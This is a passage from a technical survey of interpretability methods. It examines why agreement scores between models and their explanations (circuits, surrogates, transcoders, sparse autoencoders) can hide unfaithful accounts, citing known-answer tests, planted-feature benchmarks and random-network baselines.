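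The last two rows of the table show where the networks differ. At (2, −1, 0, 0), the two-step network outputs 1 because the large difference between a and b makes up for the missing difference between c and d. The lookup outputs 0. A replacement model is supposed to reproduce the original's behaviour, including its mistakes, so the lookup fails here even though 0 looks like the better answer when c and d are equal. In the last row, setting units $e$ to $h$ to zero makes the two-step network output 0 on every input, while the lookup has no such units and its outputs stay the same.

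Breaking the tie by choosing the simpler network would pick the wrong one here. The lookup has four ReLU units, and the two-step network has five. A preference for sparse activity would also favour the lookup, which has an average of 0.25 active units over the 16 true-or-false inputs, compared with 1.25 in the two-step network.

### How many explanations fit one network

Such rivals also occur in trained networks, where nobody designed them. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for them in networks small enough to examine completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR. They ran every possible circuit in it as a network on its own. A circuit here is any selection of neurons and connections that links the inputs to the output. Of these circuits, 85 reproduced the full network's behaviour perfectly.

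They then listed the consistent ways to read each circuit's neurons as logic gates. A reading was consistent if running the neurons and then translating the result into true or false gave the same value as translating first and then applying the gate. The average circuit had 535.8 consistent readings, for a total of about 45,500 across all circuits.

Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from algorithms to neurons. They took two of the 56 candidate algorithms for XOR that they could write with a few AND, OR and NOT operations, and looked for groups of neurons that corresponded to each algorithm's intermediate steps. To qualify, a group had to respond correctly when the researchers swapped in values from other inputs (see the section on interventions). They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. So even a causal criterion, which is stricter than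 agreement on outputs, did not single out one explanation.

As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for candidate algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four gates. Méloux and colleagues had expected this, because a network that computes more gates has less spare capacity.

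These totals overstate the number of substantially different explanations. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons. A circuit with one extra, harmless connection also counts as new. Still, two different algorithms that both fit perfectly are a problem however explanations are counted.

Other researchers repeated the search on an even smaller XOR network, with two neurons in each of its two hidden layers. Some perfect circuits had the same number of connections in different arrangements, so the researchers could not choose between them by counting connections. Comparing raw output scores instead of true-or-false answers did not identify a clearly best circuit either.

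It is harder to tell whether this holds for language models, because nobody can list all the circuits in one. Méloux and colleagues also examined a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They concede that the problem might disappear in large models, but think anyone who believes it does should explain why.

The evidence from language models is mixed. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, changing the input statistics but not the task led a search algorithm to structurally different circuits. These circuits were functionally interchangeable, so a researcher who found only one would miss little. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way, and the resulting circuits were not interchangeable,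 so the published mechanism would depend partly on who did the analysis. The model's confidence may also matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in three families of pre-trained language models, and found that alternative circuits were common when the model was unsure of its answer and less common when it was confident.

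Separately trained networks can also behave alike but compute differently. He, Wu and colleagues (*Same behavior, different mechanism*, 2026) studied 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a state forward. All 30 had learned to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even, with 100% accuracy. The smallest set of hidden units that carried the answer had two units in ten networks, three units in nineteen and four units in one.

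The same held for six language models with the architecture of GPT-2 small, which completed sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with between 98.9% and 99.8% accuracy. GPT-2 small itself needed three attention heads to carry the answer. The other five, which differed from one another only in the random seed used for training, needed two each, though under a stricter threshold some needed two and others three. An explanation of one of these models that actually described another could therefore score well on agreement and still give the wrong number of heads.

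### Surrogates that mislead

The same difficulty came up earlier, when researchers used readable surrogates to explain opaque classifiers. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) pointed out that a surrogate that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time. If users can't tell which explanations are wrong, they have no basis for trusting any of them.

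Rudin's other objection applies however high the agreement is, because a surrogate can make nearly the same predictions as the original model from completely different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that this model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But because race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, a surrogate can use race to reproduce predictions that the original model makes from age and criminal history alone. Rudin does not claim to know how COMPAS works, but argues that ProPublica's surrogate couldn't show it.

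In that case the surrogate may have made a model look more biased than it was. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how a company could do the reverse and present a biased model as fair. They trained a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, on each of two datasets. One came from the 1994 US census, with the task of predicting who earns more than $50,000 a year, and the other from ProPublica's records of offenders in Florida. They measured unfairness as the gap between two groups in the rate of positive predictions:

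$$\text{unfairness}=\big|P(\hat y=1\mid s=1)-P(\hat y=1\mid s=0)\big|$$

where $s$ marks the group, by gender in the first dataset and by race in the second. Then they searched for short lists of if-then rules that minimised

$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement}+\beta\cdot\text{unfairness}+\lambda K$$

Here disagreement is measured against the forest's predictions, $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ sets how much weight the search gives to apparent fairness. The researchers chose the list with the highest fidelity among those at most half as unfair as the forest. They also used an auditing program to rank the attributes by their influence on the predictions.

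| | Census income | Florida offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Unfairness of the forest | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Unfairness of the rule list | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Fidelity of the rule list | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Rank of the sensitive attribute in the forest | 2nd | 5th |
| Rank of the sensitive attribute in the rule list | last | 13th |

An auditor who saw only the rule list for the census data would conclude that gender hardly mattered, although it was the second most influential attribute in the forest.

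Single decisions were even easier to whitewash, because a surrogate for one decision only has to match the model's answer for one person. Aïvodji and colleagues looked at 2,634 women whom the census model had rejected and whose nearest neighbours in the data showed a gender gap. For each woman, they found a rule list that reproduced her rejection and had no gender gap among those neighbours.

The unfairness scores and the attribute rankings reveal different weaknesses of the fidelity score. Unfairness, as defined here, depends only on the predictions, so a rule list that agreed with the forest about everybody would be exactly as unfair. The improvement must therefore come from the 9.2% of people on whom they disagreed. The fidelity score counts these disagreements like any others and doesn't show that they nearly eliminate the gap. The attribute ranking, however, could change even with perfect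 agreement, because other attributes can stand in for gender, just as race could stand in for age and criminal history in the COMPAS example.

Aïvodji and colleagues noticed that their rule lists fitted new people slightly less well than the group they were made for, which suggested a way to detect the manipulation. Their follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), used four datasets and four measures of fairness. Surrogates with less than half the original model's unfairness kept a fidelity above 92% for census income, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for COMPAS and 90% for credit defaults. Their fidelity was about as high for people outside the original group, and even for other models trained on the same task, so a drop in fidelity would rarely expose a manipulated explanation.

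They suggested instead reporting the range of unfairness across all high-fidelity surrogates. If some are fair and others are not, high fidelity does not settle whether the model is fair. Later detection work also addresses a different deception, in which the company changes its model's answers to the auditor. On census income data, the method in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) detected randomly changed answers with 80% probability and shifted scores with 57% probability. It does not help detect a false explanation of how a model produces its unaltered answers.

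### Matching the intermediate steps as well

Comparing intermediate states removes many of these rivals. The lookup would fail immediately, because it never computes $e$ to $h$.

He and colleagues show that two networks with matching outputs can differ internally. They built a recurrent network of four noisy units and a feed-forward chain, in which signals only move forward. When the output is read after a fixed delay, both networks have the same probability of producing each output given each input. But their integrated information, a measure of how strongly the parts of a system depend on one another, is 0.28 bits for the recurrent network and zero for the chain. They also prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a feed-forward counterpart with the same output probabilities.

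To measure the evidence, they define $D^*$ as the information that each trial provides, under the best experimental design, for separating the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make a claim false. If the researcher accepts an error probability of at most $\alpha$, the expected number of trials needed to establish the claim is at least

$$\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{D^*}$$

When an experiment only sets the input and reads the output at that delay, $D^*$ is zero, so no number of trials can distinguish the recurrent network from the chain. Recording one unit inside the network gave odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units gave the same odds after about four trials.

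Incomplete recordings can still hide large differences between networks. When He and colleagues left one of the four units unrecorded, networks whose integrated information differed by as much as 1.13 bits produced identical data over one step. The maximum integrated information for a system of this size is 1.21 bits.

If a network has a residual stream, even a complete match may not show which of the available values a layer uses. In the hand-built network, the second layer receives both $e$ to $h$ and the original inputs $a$ to $d$, which the residual stream carries forward. A replacement for that layer could ignore $e$ to $h$ and compute the lookup from $a$ to $d$. Combined with a correct first layer, it would match every intermediate state and every output on the whole range from −1 to 1. Setting $e$ to $h$ to zero would still reveal the difference. There is much less room for error than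 before, though, because the replacement now has to compute the right intermediate values.

Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that it may not matter if several explanations fit, as long as the chosen one helps people predict and control the model. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. The comparison holds only for explanations that work equally well for everything their users want to do. Someone who used the lookup to decide which units of the two-step network were safe to delete, for instance, would break the network. Interpretability researchers disagree about whether an explanation's failures matter if they never show up in the model's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. The section on such inputs discusses this dispute.

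### When agreement on outputs is enough

One agreement score can settle a claim that is only about outputs if it covers the whole domain. Sixteen comparisons are enough to show that the hand-built network computes its logical function on true-or-false inputs. If a company replaces a slow classifier with a fast one and needs the same decisions on a fixed list of cases, comparing the two on that list is enough.

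Most domains have too many inputs to run them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. A proof can cover inputs that nobody has run, as the argument with $u$ and $v$ did for infinitely many of them, but it requires some knowledge of how the networks work.

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used knowledge of how trained models work to prove bounds on their accuracy. They trained 151 small transformers, each with one attention head and no MLP, to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Because the right answer is always the maximum, a model's accuracy is also its top-1 agreement with the one-line program "output the maximum". There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run them all and measure how far the accuracy guaranteed by a shorter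 proof falls below the model's actual accuracy.

They studied the model's weights and found that the attention head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up, and copies the number it attends to. Their proofs use this explanation to avoid some of the computation. Where the explanation doesn't cover part of the model, the proof assumes the values that would lower accuracy the most. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the accuracy over all inputs.

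| Proof | Knowledge used | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | None: run every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.92% |
| Cubic | The model's three separate paths | $2^{25}$ | 95.31% |
| Sub-cubic | The full explanation | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |

The cubic proof uses the fact that if one of these models is right on certain simpler sequences, with at most three different numbers, it must also be right on the more complicated sequences related to them. This cuts the number of operations by a factor of about four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points.

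The quality of the explanation affects the guarantee. Several of the shorter proofs treat attention as if it depended only on the size of the number attended to. Gross and colleagues found that the more accurate this assumption was for a particular model, the higher the guaranteed accuracy tended to be, even among proofs of the same length. The relationship was loose, accounting for 41% of the variation in the type of proof with the clearest trend. On this basis, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to assess the accuracy and simplicity of any mechanistic explanation.

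Both qualities are needed because a strong guarantee alone does not show understanding. Brute force gives the best guarantee in the table without using any explanation. An explanation is supported when it makes a proof much shorter without weakening the guarantee much, so even here the evidence for a mechanism requires two numbers, the length of the proof and the strength of its guarantee.

Gross and colleagues also ran into a serious obstacle to extending their proofs to larger models. When they approximated several of a model's weight matrices separately, each error was small. But a proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way, and that worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation for why such errors don't build up in practice. A network with dozens of layers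 would have many more places where they could.

### Readable models that make the decisions themselves

Agreement with an original model also stops mattering if there is no separate original. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends building a readable model and using it instead of explaining an unreadable one. She reports that a model of three if-then rules, based on age, sex and the number of earlier offences, predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS. An algorithm called CORELS found these rules in the data, and Aïvodji and colleagues used a modified version of it to produce their misleading rule lists. If a court uses a rule list to make its predictions, the rules are the procedure behind each one, but if a company offers a rule list as an account of a random forest, the forest may be doing something else.

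*No silver bullet*, a reply to this position, argues that nobody has rigorously defined "interpretable model" and that models such as decision trees need explanations too. The concern about readability is fair, since a person can misread a long list of rules, but such models still avoid the problem of a surrogate that differs from the model in use.

For language models, this solution would mean running the replacement model instead of the original and accepting worse predictions, like those of GPT-4 with the SAE described earlier.

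## Tests on models whose computation is known

The previous section showed that a wrong account of a network can score perfectly, but not that interpretability methods produce such accounts. Researchers can check whether they do with a known-answer test. They build a model whose computation they know, or generate activations from features they have chosen, and apply the method as usual. They can then compare the method's account with the truth and see whether any errors lowered the agreement score.

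### A transcoder that memorises an input

Olah's toy example is a single layer that replaces each number in a list with its absolute value. Two ReLU units per number do this exactly:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

Each input $x_i$ has two units, one that responds to positive values and one that responds to negative values, and no unit uses more than one input. In the training data, each $x_i$ is either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data learns the true units almost exactly.

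Olah then made one data point, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, come up repeatedly. When it made up 5% of the data, the transcoder learned an additional feature, which contributes

$$p\cdot\text{ReLU}(k\,p\cdot x - b)$$

to the output. If $k$ is 1 and $b$ is 2, for example, then $p\cdot x$ is 3 at the repeated point, so the feature has an activity of 1 and outputs exactly $p$. It is silent unless the first three inputs add up to more than 2. Olah calls this a "datapoint feature". The transcoder's ordinary features for the first three inputs also shifted, so that they no longer responded to $p$.

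The transcoder's output at $p$ is still right, but its mechanism is wrong. If the second input falls from 1 to 0.9, only the second output of the true layer changes. In the transcoder, with the numbers above, the datapoint feature falls to 0.9 and lowers all three outputs. Someone who read the transcoder's features would conclude that the layer recognises $p$ as a pattern, when it handles every input separately. To fix this, Olah proposes matching the layer's derivatives as well as its outputs, which is discussed further in the section on derivative and retraining tests.

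The true solution needs three active features at $p$, but the datapoint feature produces the same output alone. If training adds a penalty $s$ for each active feature and $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data, memorising $p$ lowers the average penalty per example by about $2rs$. It also makes the transcoder somewhat less accurate on other inputs, because the shifted features no longer compute exact absolute values. Memorisation should therefore lower the total loss only when $r \times s$ is large enough. Olah varied the repetition and the sparsity penalty and found that their product did control whether datapoint features formed.

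Olah's note is preliminary. His measure of memorisation is crude, as he says himself, and the original model is a single artificial layer. But both conditions are common in practice, because transcoder training normally penalises activity and web text contains many repeated passages. A datapoint feature in a language model's transcoder would still be hard to interpret, because language models probably memorise some passages themselves, and in those cases the feature would be correct.

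### A cross-layer transcoder that skips a step

The two-step network for (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) comes from *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (Lange et al., 2026). Lange and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder with 32 features per layer on all 16 true-or-false inputs. The transcoder reconstructed the outputs of both layers perfectly, even with an average of about one active feature per layer.

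With enough pressure towards sparsity, the CLT used no second-layer features. In the run that the researchers examined most closely, just eight first-layer features wrote the intermediate values $e$ to $h$ into the first layer's output and the final answer into the second layer's output. Four of them corresponded to the four input combinations for which the answer is true. The other four detected that one of the XORs was false and cancelled unwanted contributions.

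In the original network, the second layer computes the answer from the intermediate values $e$ to $h$. In the CLT's circuit, the answer and the intermediate values each come directly from the inputs, and nothing connects them. Ordinary training produced the kind of replacement described in the previous section, which matches every activation but ignores the intermediate values.

Lange and colleagues also trained ordinary per-layer transcoders on the network, and these found the right circuit. Their second-layer features read only $e$ to $h$ and became active only when the answer was true, as in the original. The other method did not find this circuit, but both reconstructed everything perfectly, so the reconstruction score could not distinguish them.

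The sparsity penalty explains why the CLT learns the shortcut. Each CLT feature has a separate decoder, the vector it adds when active, for every layer it writes to. In the kind of CLT used here, the penalty depends on a feature's activity and on the length of all its decoders joined into one vector. Joining $N$ decoders of length 1 gives a vector of length $\sqrt{N}$, so a feature that writes to four layers counts as 2, while four separate features would count as 4. For 18 layers the figures are 4.2 and 18. Once a first-layer feature is active, using it to write a later layer's output as well adds less to the penalty than activating another feature there. Some training methods fix the number of active features instead, and extra decoders then add no penalty.

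However, a shallow network usually needs many more units than a deep one to do the same job, which should discourage shortcuts. The researchers accept this in principle but still expect at least a partial collapse in larger models. They also concede that a lookup table, which is easy to build for 16 possible inputs, may be infeasible in a language model.

When the researchers posted their results online, one commenter asked them to run the CLT on inputs other than true and false and show that its outputs there differ from the original model's. The commenter thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about unfamiliar inputs. One of the researchers liked the proposed test but thought faithfulness requires more than matching outputs, because two models can agree on every input and still compute differently, like the two sorting algorithms. The hand-written lookup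 in the previous section fails on the input (2, −1, 0, 0), so the trained CLT may well fail there too.

Another commenter thought that a CLT with one layer of features could solve the task faithfully. The reply was that the original model takes two steps, so a one-step account of it is wrong however well the CLT reconstructs the activations. They disagree about what a CLT is for. A one-step CLT would be fine for predicting outputs on the 16 inputs, but it couldn't be used to determine whether the model computes intermediate results.

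A third commenter had already tried a version of the obvious fix, adding up the decoder lengths for each layer instead of joining the decoders first. In CLTs for Qwen 3, this made little difference to how active features were spread over the layers. This is one informal report, but it suggests the form of the penalty may not be the whole explanation.

### Signs of skipped steps in language models

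Nobody knows the true circuits of a language model, so Lange and colleagues looked for side effects of the shortcut. If CLTs move computation into early features, they should have many active features in early layers and few in late ones.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) and a set of per-layer transcoders for GPT-2 small on 100 million tokens, with 10,000 features per layer and an average of about 12 to 15 active. The CLT often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later layers. The per-layer transcoders had similar numbers throughout, although the researchers trained all their layers jointly to make the comparison fair. The unevenness therefore seems to come from the CLT rather than from GPT-2's activations. It doesn't show that the early features skip steps, because a CLT is supposed to represent a persistent feature once, at the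 layer where it first appears, which would also give early layers more active features.

In Gemma 2 2B, a model from Google, researchers traced circuits for several dozen prompts and summed the positive contributions to the most probable next token. The total grew steadily with depth when they used per-layer transcoders, but nearly all of it came from the first two layers when they used a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). They took the two types of transcoder, already trained, from different projects, so differences in training could explain some of the contrast.

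The most detailed case concerns the MIT software licence, which Gemma has memorised. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model predicts "sell". The per-layer transcoders showed two groups of late features behind this prediction, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs. The verb features also responded to 11 of 20 newly written prompts containing lists of such verbs, and to none of 20 control prompts. Turning them down made the model predict "selling" instead of "sell", and had a similar effect on a made-up licence.

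The researchers found no features in the CLT that correspond to the verb features. The CLT's features for "sell" connected mainly to features in the first two layers that track individual tokens or are active almost everywhere. A reader would conclude from the CLT's graph that Gemma recites the licence from memory, but from the other graph that it combines general grammar with a little memorisation.

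Lange and colleagues favour the second account but say they can't be certain. Gemma might use a lookup table, in which case the CLT would be right and the other transcoders' intermediate steps would not exist in Gemma. Turning down the verb features shows that they can affect the prediction, which counts against a pure lookup but does not establish the rest of the circuit. A commenter objected that the CLT might just have missed one feature in this case. One of the researchers replied that the sparsity penalty encourages such omissions, and that they were working on more cases. The researchers call the language-model evidence "preliminary" in their abstract.

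### Planted features in synthetic data

An SAE has an easier job than a transcoder, since it only has to find the features in a vector. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether SAEs manage this when someone has planted the features. They chose 3,200 random directions $f_i$ in a space of 100 dimensions and generated activations as

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\,c_i\,f_i$$

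where $b_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is active and 0 if not, and $c_i$ is a random strength, usually close to 1. On average, 20 features were active at once. The researchers gave each SAE the right dictionary size and the right target for the number of active features, which nobody could do for a real model.

They scored each planted feature by its cosine similarity to the nearest learned feature, which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. They tested four types of SAE that differ in how they limit feature activity. TopK keeps the 20 most active features on every input. BatchTopK keeps the most active features across a batch, so one input may use more than 20 and another fewer. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and Matryoshka arranges its features in a hierarchy.

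| SAE type | Recovered when all features are equally common | Recovered when some are much rarer |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7–9% |
| JumpReLU | almost none | 7–9% |
| Matryoshka | almost none | 7–9% |
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |

With equally common features, the three unsuccessful types still explained about 67% of the variance in the activations. With unequal frequencies, which are closer to what researchers see in language models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance but recovered anywhere from 7% to 43% of the features. Explained variance would therefore have given no reason to pick TopK over the others.

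Such scores are possible because 3,200 directions are a lot for 100 dimensions. Even if the directions are random, the closest one to a given vector typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.35 to it and accounts for about 12% of its squared length. Subtracting the closest match from what remains, 20 times in all, would leave about $0.88^{20}$, or 8%, of the original squared length. Each feature that really is active has a similarity of only about $1/\sqrt{20}$, or 0.22, to the activation vector, so a wrong feature can easily look like a better match than a right one.

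When the frequencies are unequal, an SAE can also ignore the rare features with little penalty. The most frequent 8% of the planted features account for about 55% of all activity, while the rarest was active about once in 300,000 examples. The SAEs recovered almost only the most frequent features. Rare features can still matter a great deal, like the refusals in the earlier example.

TopK's 99.9% shows that the task with equal frequencies is possible. Korznikov and colleagues attribute its success to the strict limit it applies to every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions. But the advantage did not carry over to real activations. On Gemma 2 2B, TopK SAEs with some of their weights frozen at random values did nearly as well on the usual metrics as fully trained ones (see the section on random and untrained baselines). The researchers conclude that TopK's success is an artefact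 of the simplified data.

The planted features also switch on and off independently, but features in a real network are correlated. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlations would only make the task harder. They tested the same SAEs on SynthSAEBench, a synthetic benchmark with correlated features, and TopK again recovered features best.

### Transformers with planted circuits

Testing methods that look for circuits requires a transformer with a known circuit. One way to get one is to write a program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to things a transformer can do. A tool called Tracr then compiles the program into the weights of a working transformer, so we know its circuit for certain.

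Compiled transformers are very unlike trained ones. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out that most weights and activations in compiled transformers are zero and that no two features share the same neurons. A method could do well on such a model just by finding the nonzero parts. To avoid this, Gupta and colleagues trained new transformers to carry out the compiled programs. The training used interchange interventions, which replace an internal value with the one it would have on a different input.

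Suppose a program computes an intermediate value that a particular attention head in the new transformer should hold. The researchers run both the program and the transformer on input A, replace that value in each with the one from input B, and train the transformer to match the program's output. An earlier version of this training stopped there, and components outside the planned circuit often still affected the output. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped values in those components and trained the transformer to keep its output unchanged. They trained their 16 main models until each one passed both checks on every validation example.

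The resulting collection, InterpBench, has 86 small transformers. In the plotted example, the weight distribution is close to that of a normally trained model. The transformers' circuits also appear harder to find than those in compiled models.

Even in these models, which components seem to matter depends somewhat on the test. When Gupta and colleagues replaced components with their average activation, only those in the planted circuit mattered, but when they set components to zero, some outside it mattered too. They say this may mean that the circuits are "not entirely true", though many researchers consider zeroing an unreliable test. A possible reason for the difference is that their training stops the other components from varying the output but still lets them add a constant amount, which zeroing removes.

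InterpBench can distinguish between ACDC and subnetwork probing, which earlier tests could not. ACDC finds circuits by intervening on connections and observing the effect, while subnetwork probing uses gradients to learn which components to keep. The two had looked about equally good on a few circuits that people had found by hand. On InterpBench, ACDC was clearly better ($p \approx 0.0004$), and a randomly chosen ACDC result would beat a randomly chosen subnetwork probing result about 74% of the time.

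This result may partly reflect how the researchers made the models. They found that gradients in their transformers were very small, possibly because the models had been trained to perfection, which would disadvantage a method that relies on gradients. A variant of another gradient method, averaging over several points, did about as well as ACDC.

Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, used the same training on 30 more programs, but only eight of the new models passed their check. A benchmark built this way therefore favours programs that are easy to plant. They trained a neural network on the enlarged collection to recognise circuit connections. On the median of 16 models kept out of training, it ranked a random circuit connection above a random other connection about 95% of the time. The test models came from the same process as the training models,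 so the network may partly have learned what planted circuits look like. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to models of this kind, which also lack the normalisation layers found in ordinary transformers.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) know of no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer. In *MIB*, a benchmark that compares methods across several tasks and models, they note that planted circuits are limited to fairly simple tasks because people have to design them by hand.

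### How far the results carry over

The main objection to all these tests is that a method may behave differently on a model that someone built than on one that learned from ordinary data. A single failure on a built model still refutes the claim that a high agreement score guarantees a faithful account, but it does not show how often the method fails on language models.

Gupta and colleagues go further and call InterpBench a "worst-case analysis", meaning that a method that can't find accurate circuits there won't give faithful results on state-of-the-art language models. This would follow if InterpBench's models were easier to interpret in every respect, but their observation about small gradients suggests that they aren't. A method might fail on InterpBench because of the small gradients and do better on a model without them.

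A failure is more informative when its cause is known and is also present in real models. CLTs for language models have the same lightly penalized decoders as the one for the Boolean network, so we have reason to expect them to skip some steps, and the uneven activity in GPT-2 is consistent with this. But a lookup table is much easier to build for the Boolean network's 16 inputs than for a language model's, so the second layer's complete disappearance may not generalize.

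Success on a built model is weaker evidence. For example, TopK's recovery fell by more than half when only the frequency of each feature changed. Success does show that the method can work under the conditions tested, which is a reason to continue with more realistic tests.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), who also worked on the synthetic-data experiment, later tried to narrow the gap between built and trained models in *Sparse Transformer*. They trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, of which only the eight most active contribute on any token. The model learned its computation from text, but each MLP's output is always a sum of eight known vectors, one for each active neuron.

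The neurons are also reasonable candidates for features. A language model described a neuron from examples, then used the description to predict where the neuron would be active. Its predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

The three researchers then trained an SAE and a transcoder on the middle layer, with the right dictionary size and the right number of active features:

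| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Average cosine similarity between true output vectors and their nearest learned ones | 0.465 | 0.709 |

The transcoder was better on both measures, so the agreement score ranked the two methods correctly here. The ranking held for other sparsity levels and other types of SAE. But a typical vector learned by the transcoder points about 45 degrees away from the true one (a similarity of 0.709), even though the transcoder's error of 1% looks almost perfect. For the SAE, the angle is about 62 degrees. Both similarities are well above the average of about 0.24 expected for random directions.

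This answers part of the objection, because the model processes ordinary language and nobody designed its features by hand. But the model is small and has an unusual constraint, and only the vectors that its neurons read and write are known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina had to search by ablation, as in any other model, to find which neurons work together on a prompt. For "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", they found 11 neurons that alone kept 95% of the probability of "eat". When they set those 11 to zero and left the rest of the model intact, about 20% of the probability remained, so other neurons can also produce some of the answer.

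## Comparisons with random and untrained baselines

No one knows the correct interpretation of an ordinary language model, but researchers can still check whether a metric responds to what it is meant to measure. They score a null baseline, a version of the model with nothing meaningful to find, in the same way as the real model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) cites *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo and colleagues, 2018) as the precedent for this check. Saliency maps highlight the parts of an image that matter most to a classifier's decision.

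Suppose 90% of the features in a real dictionary get an interpretability score above 0.8. If only 10% of the features in a null baseline score that high, then a score above 0.8 multiplies by 9 the odds that a feature reflects something learned. If 85% of the null features do, it multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.85, or about 1.06, so it is almost no evidence.

Researchers can randomise either the original model or the interpretability tool, here an SAE. If they randomise the model, they train the SAE as usual, but on activations from a network that has learned nothing. A high score then means that structure in the text or the architecture is enough to produce it. The SAE may still describe those activations correctly, because even a random network transforms its input in some way. If they randomise the SAE, they leave the original model intact and keep some or all of the SAE's weights at their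 random starting values. A high score then means that the metric doesn't depend on learning those weights.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

Heap and colleagues randomised the original model. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared five versions of each size. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the vectors a model first assigns to its input tokens.

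| Version | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Learned | Learned |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Learned | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned weights |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random, with the mean and variance of the learned ones | Random, as above |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | A new random vector each time a token occurs | Learned |

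They trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream at several depths and sampled 100 features from each. The language model Llama 3.1 70B wrote an explanation of each feature from examples, then used the explanation to judge whether the feature was active on the marked tokens in other examples. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect judgement gives 1.

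In the largest model, the results for the trained version and the three random versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near 0.5. The random versions did relatively worse in the smallest models. This fits earlier work on one-layer transformers, in which similar scores separated trained from random networks.

Explained variance (1 minus the FVU) was also generally closer to the trained model's value in the random versions than in the noise control. Loss recovered was no use for this comparison because a random network predicts text so badly that replacing its activations with the SAE's reconstructions makes little difference.

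The interpretability score was also insensitive to the quality of the SAE. When Heap and colleagues gave the SAEs for a one-billion-parameter model very small dictionaries and only four active features, explained variance and loss recovered got clearly worse, but the interpretability scores stayed about the same.

Many features in the random networks responded to a single token. One feature at layer 12 of the largest model, before training, was active on the word "trainers" in sentences about tennis coaching, medical simulators and running shoes. Anyone who notices the word can predict when such a feature is active, so the feature can score well even if the network hasn't learned what the word means.

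To measure this, Heap and colleagues took the passages on which a feature was most active and calculated the share $p_t$ of its total activity that fell on each token $t$. The entropy of these shares is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \ln p_t$$

The entropy of a feature's distribution over tokens is 0 if the feature responds to one token and about 3.0 if it responds equally to 20. In the trained models, the average entropy rose with depth. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in the same way, so this measure separated the trained models from the random ones.

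High entropy alone isn't evidence of meaning, though, because the noise control had high entropy throughout. In the random versions of the largest model, features that were active on a wider range of tokens tended to have worse explanations. Only the trained version had features that were active on many different tokens and still matched their explanations well. Heap and colleagues regard the entropy analysis as preliminary and say it does not measure abstractness directly.

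They also asked why a random network has describable features at all. Suppose its input is a sum of a few feature directions plus noise, $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ is mostly zeros. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$$

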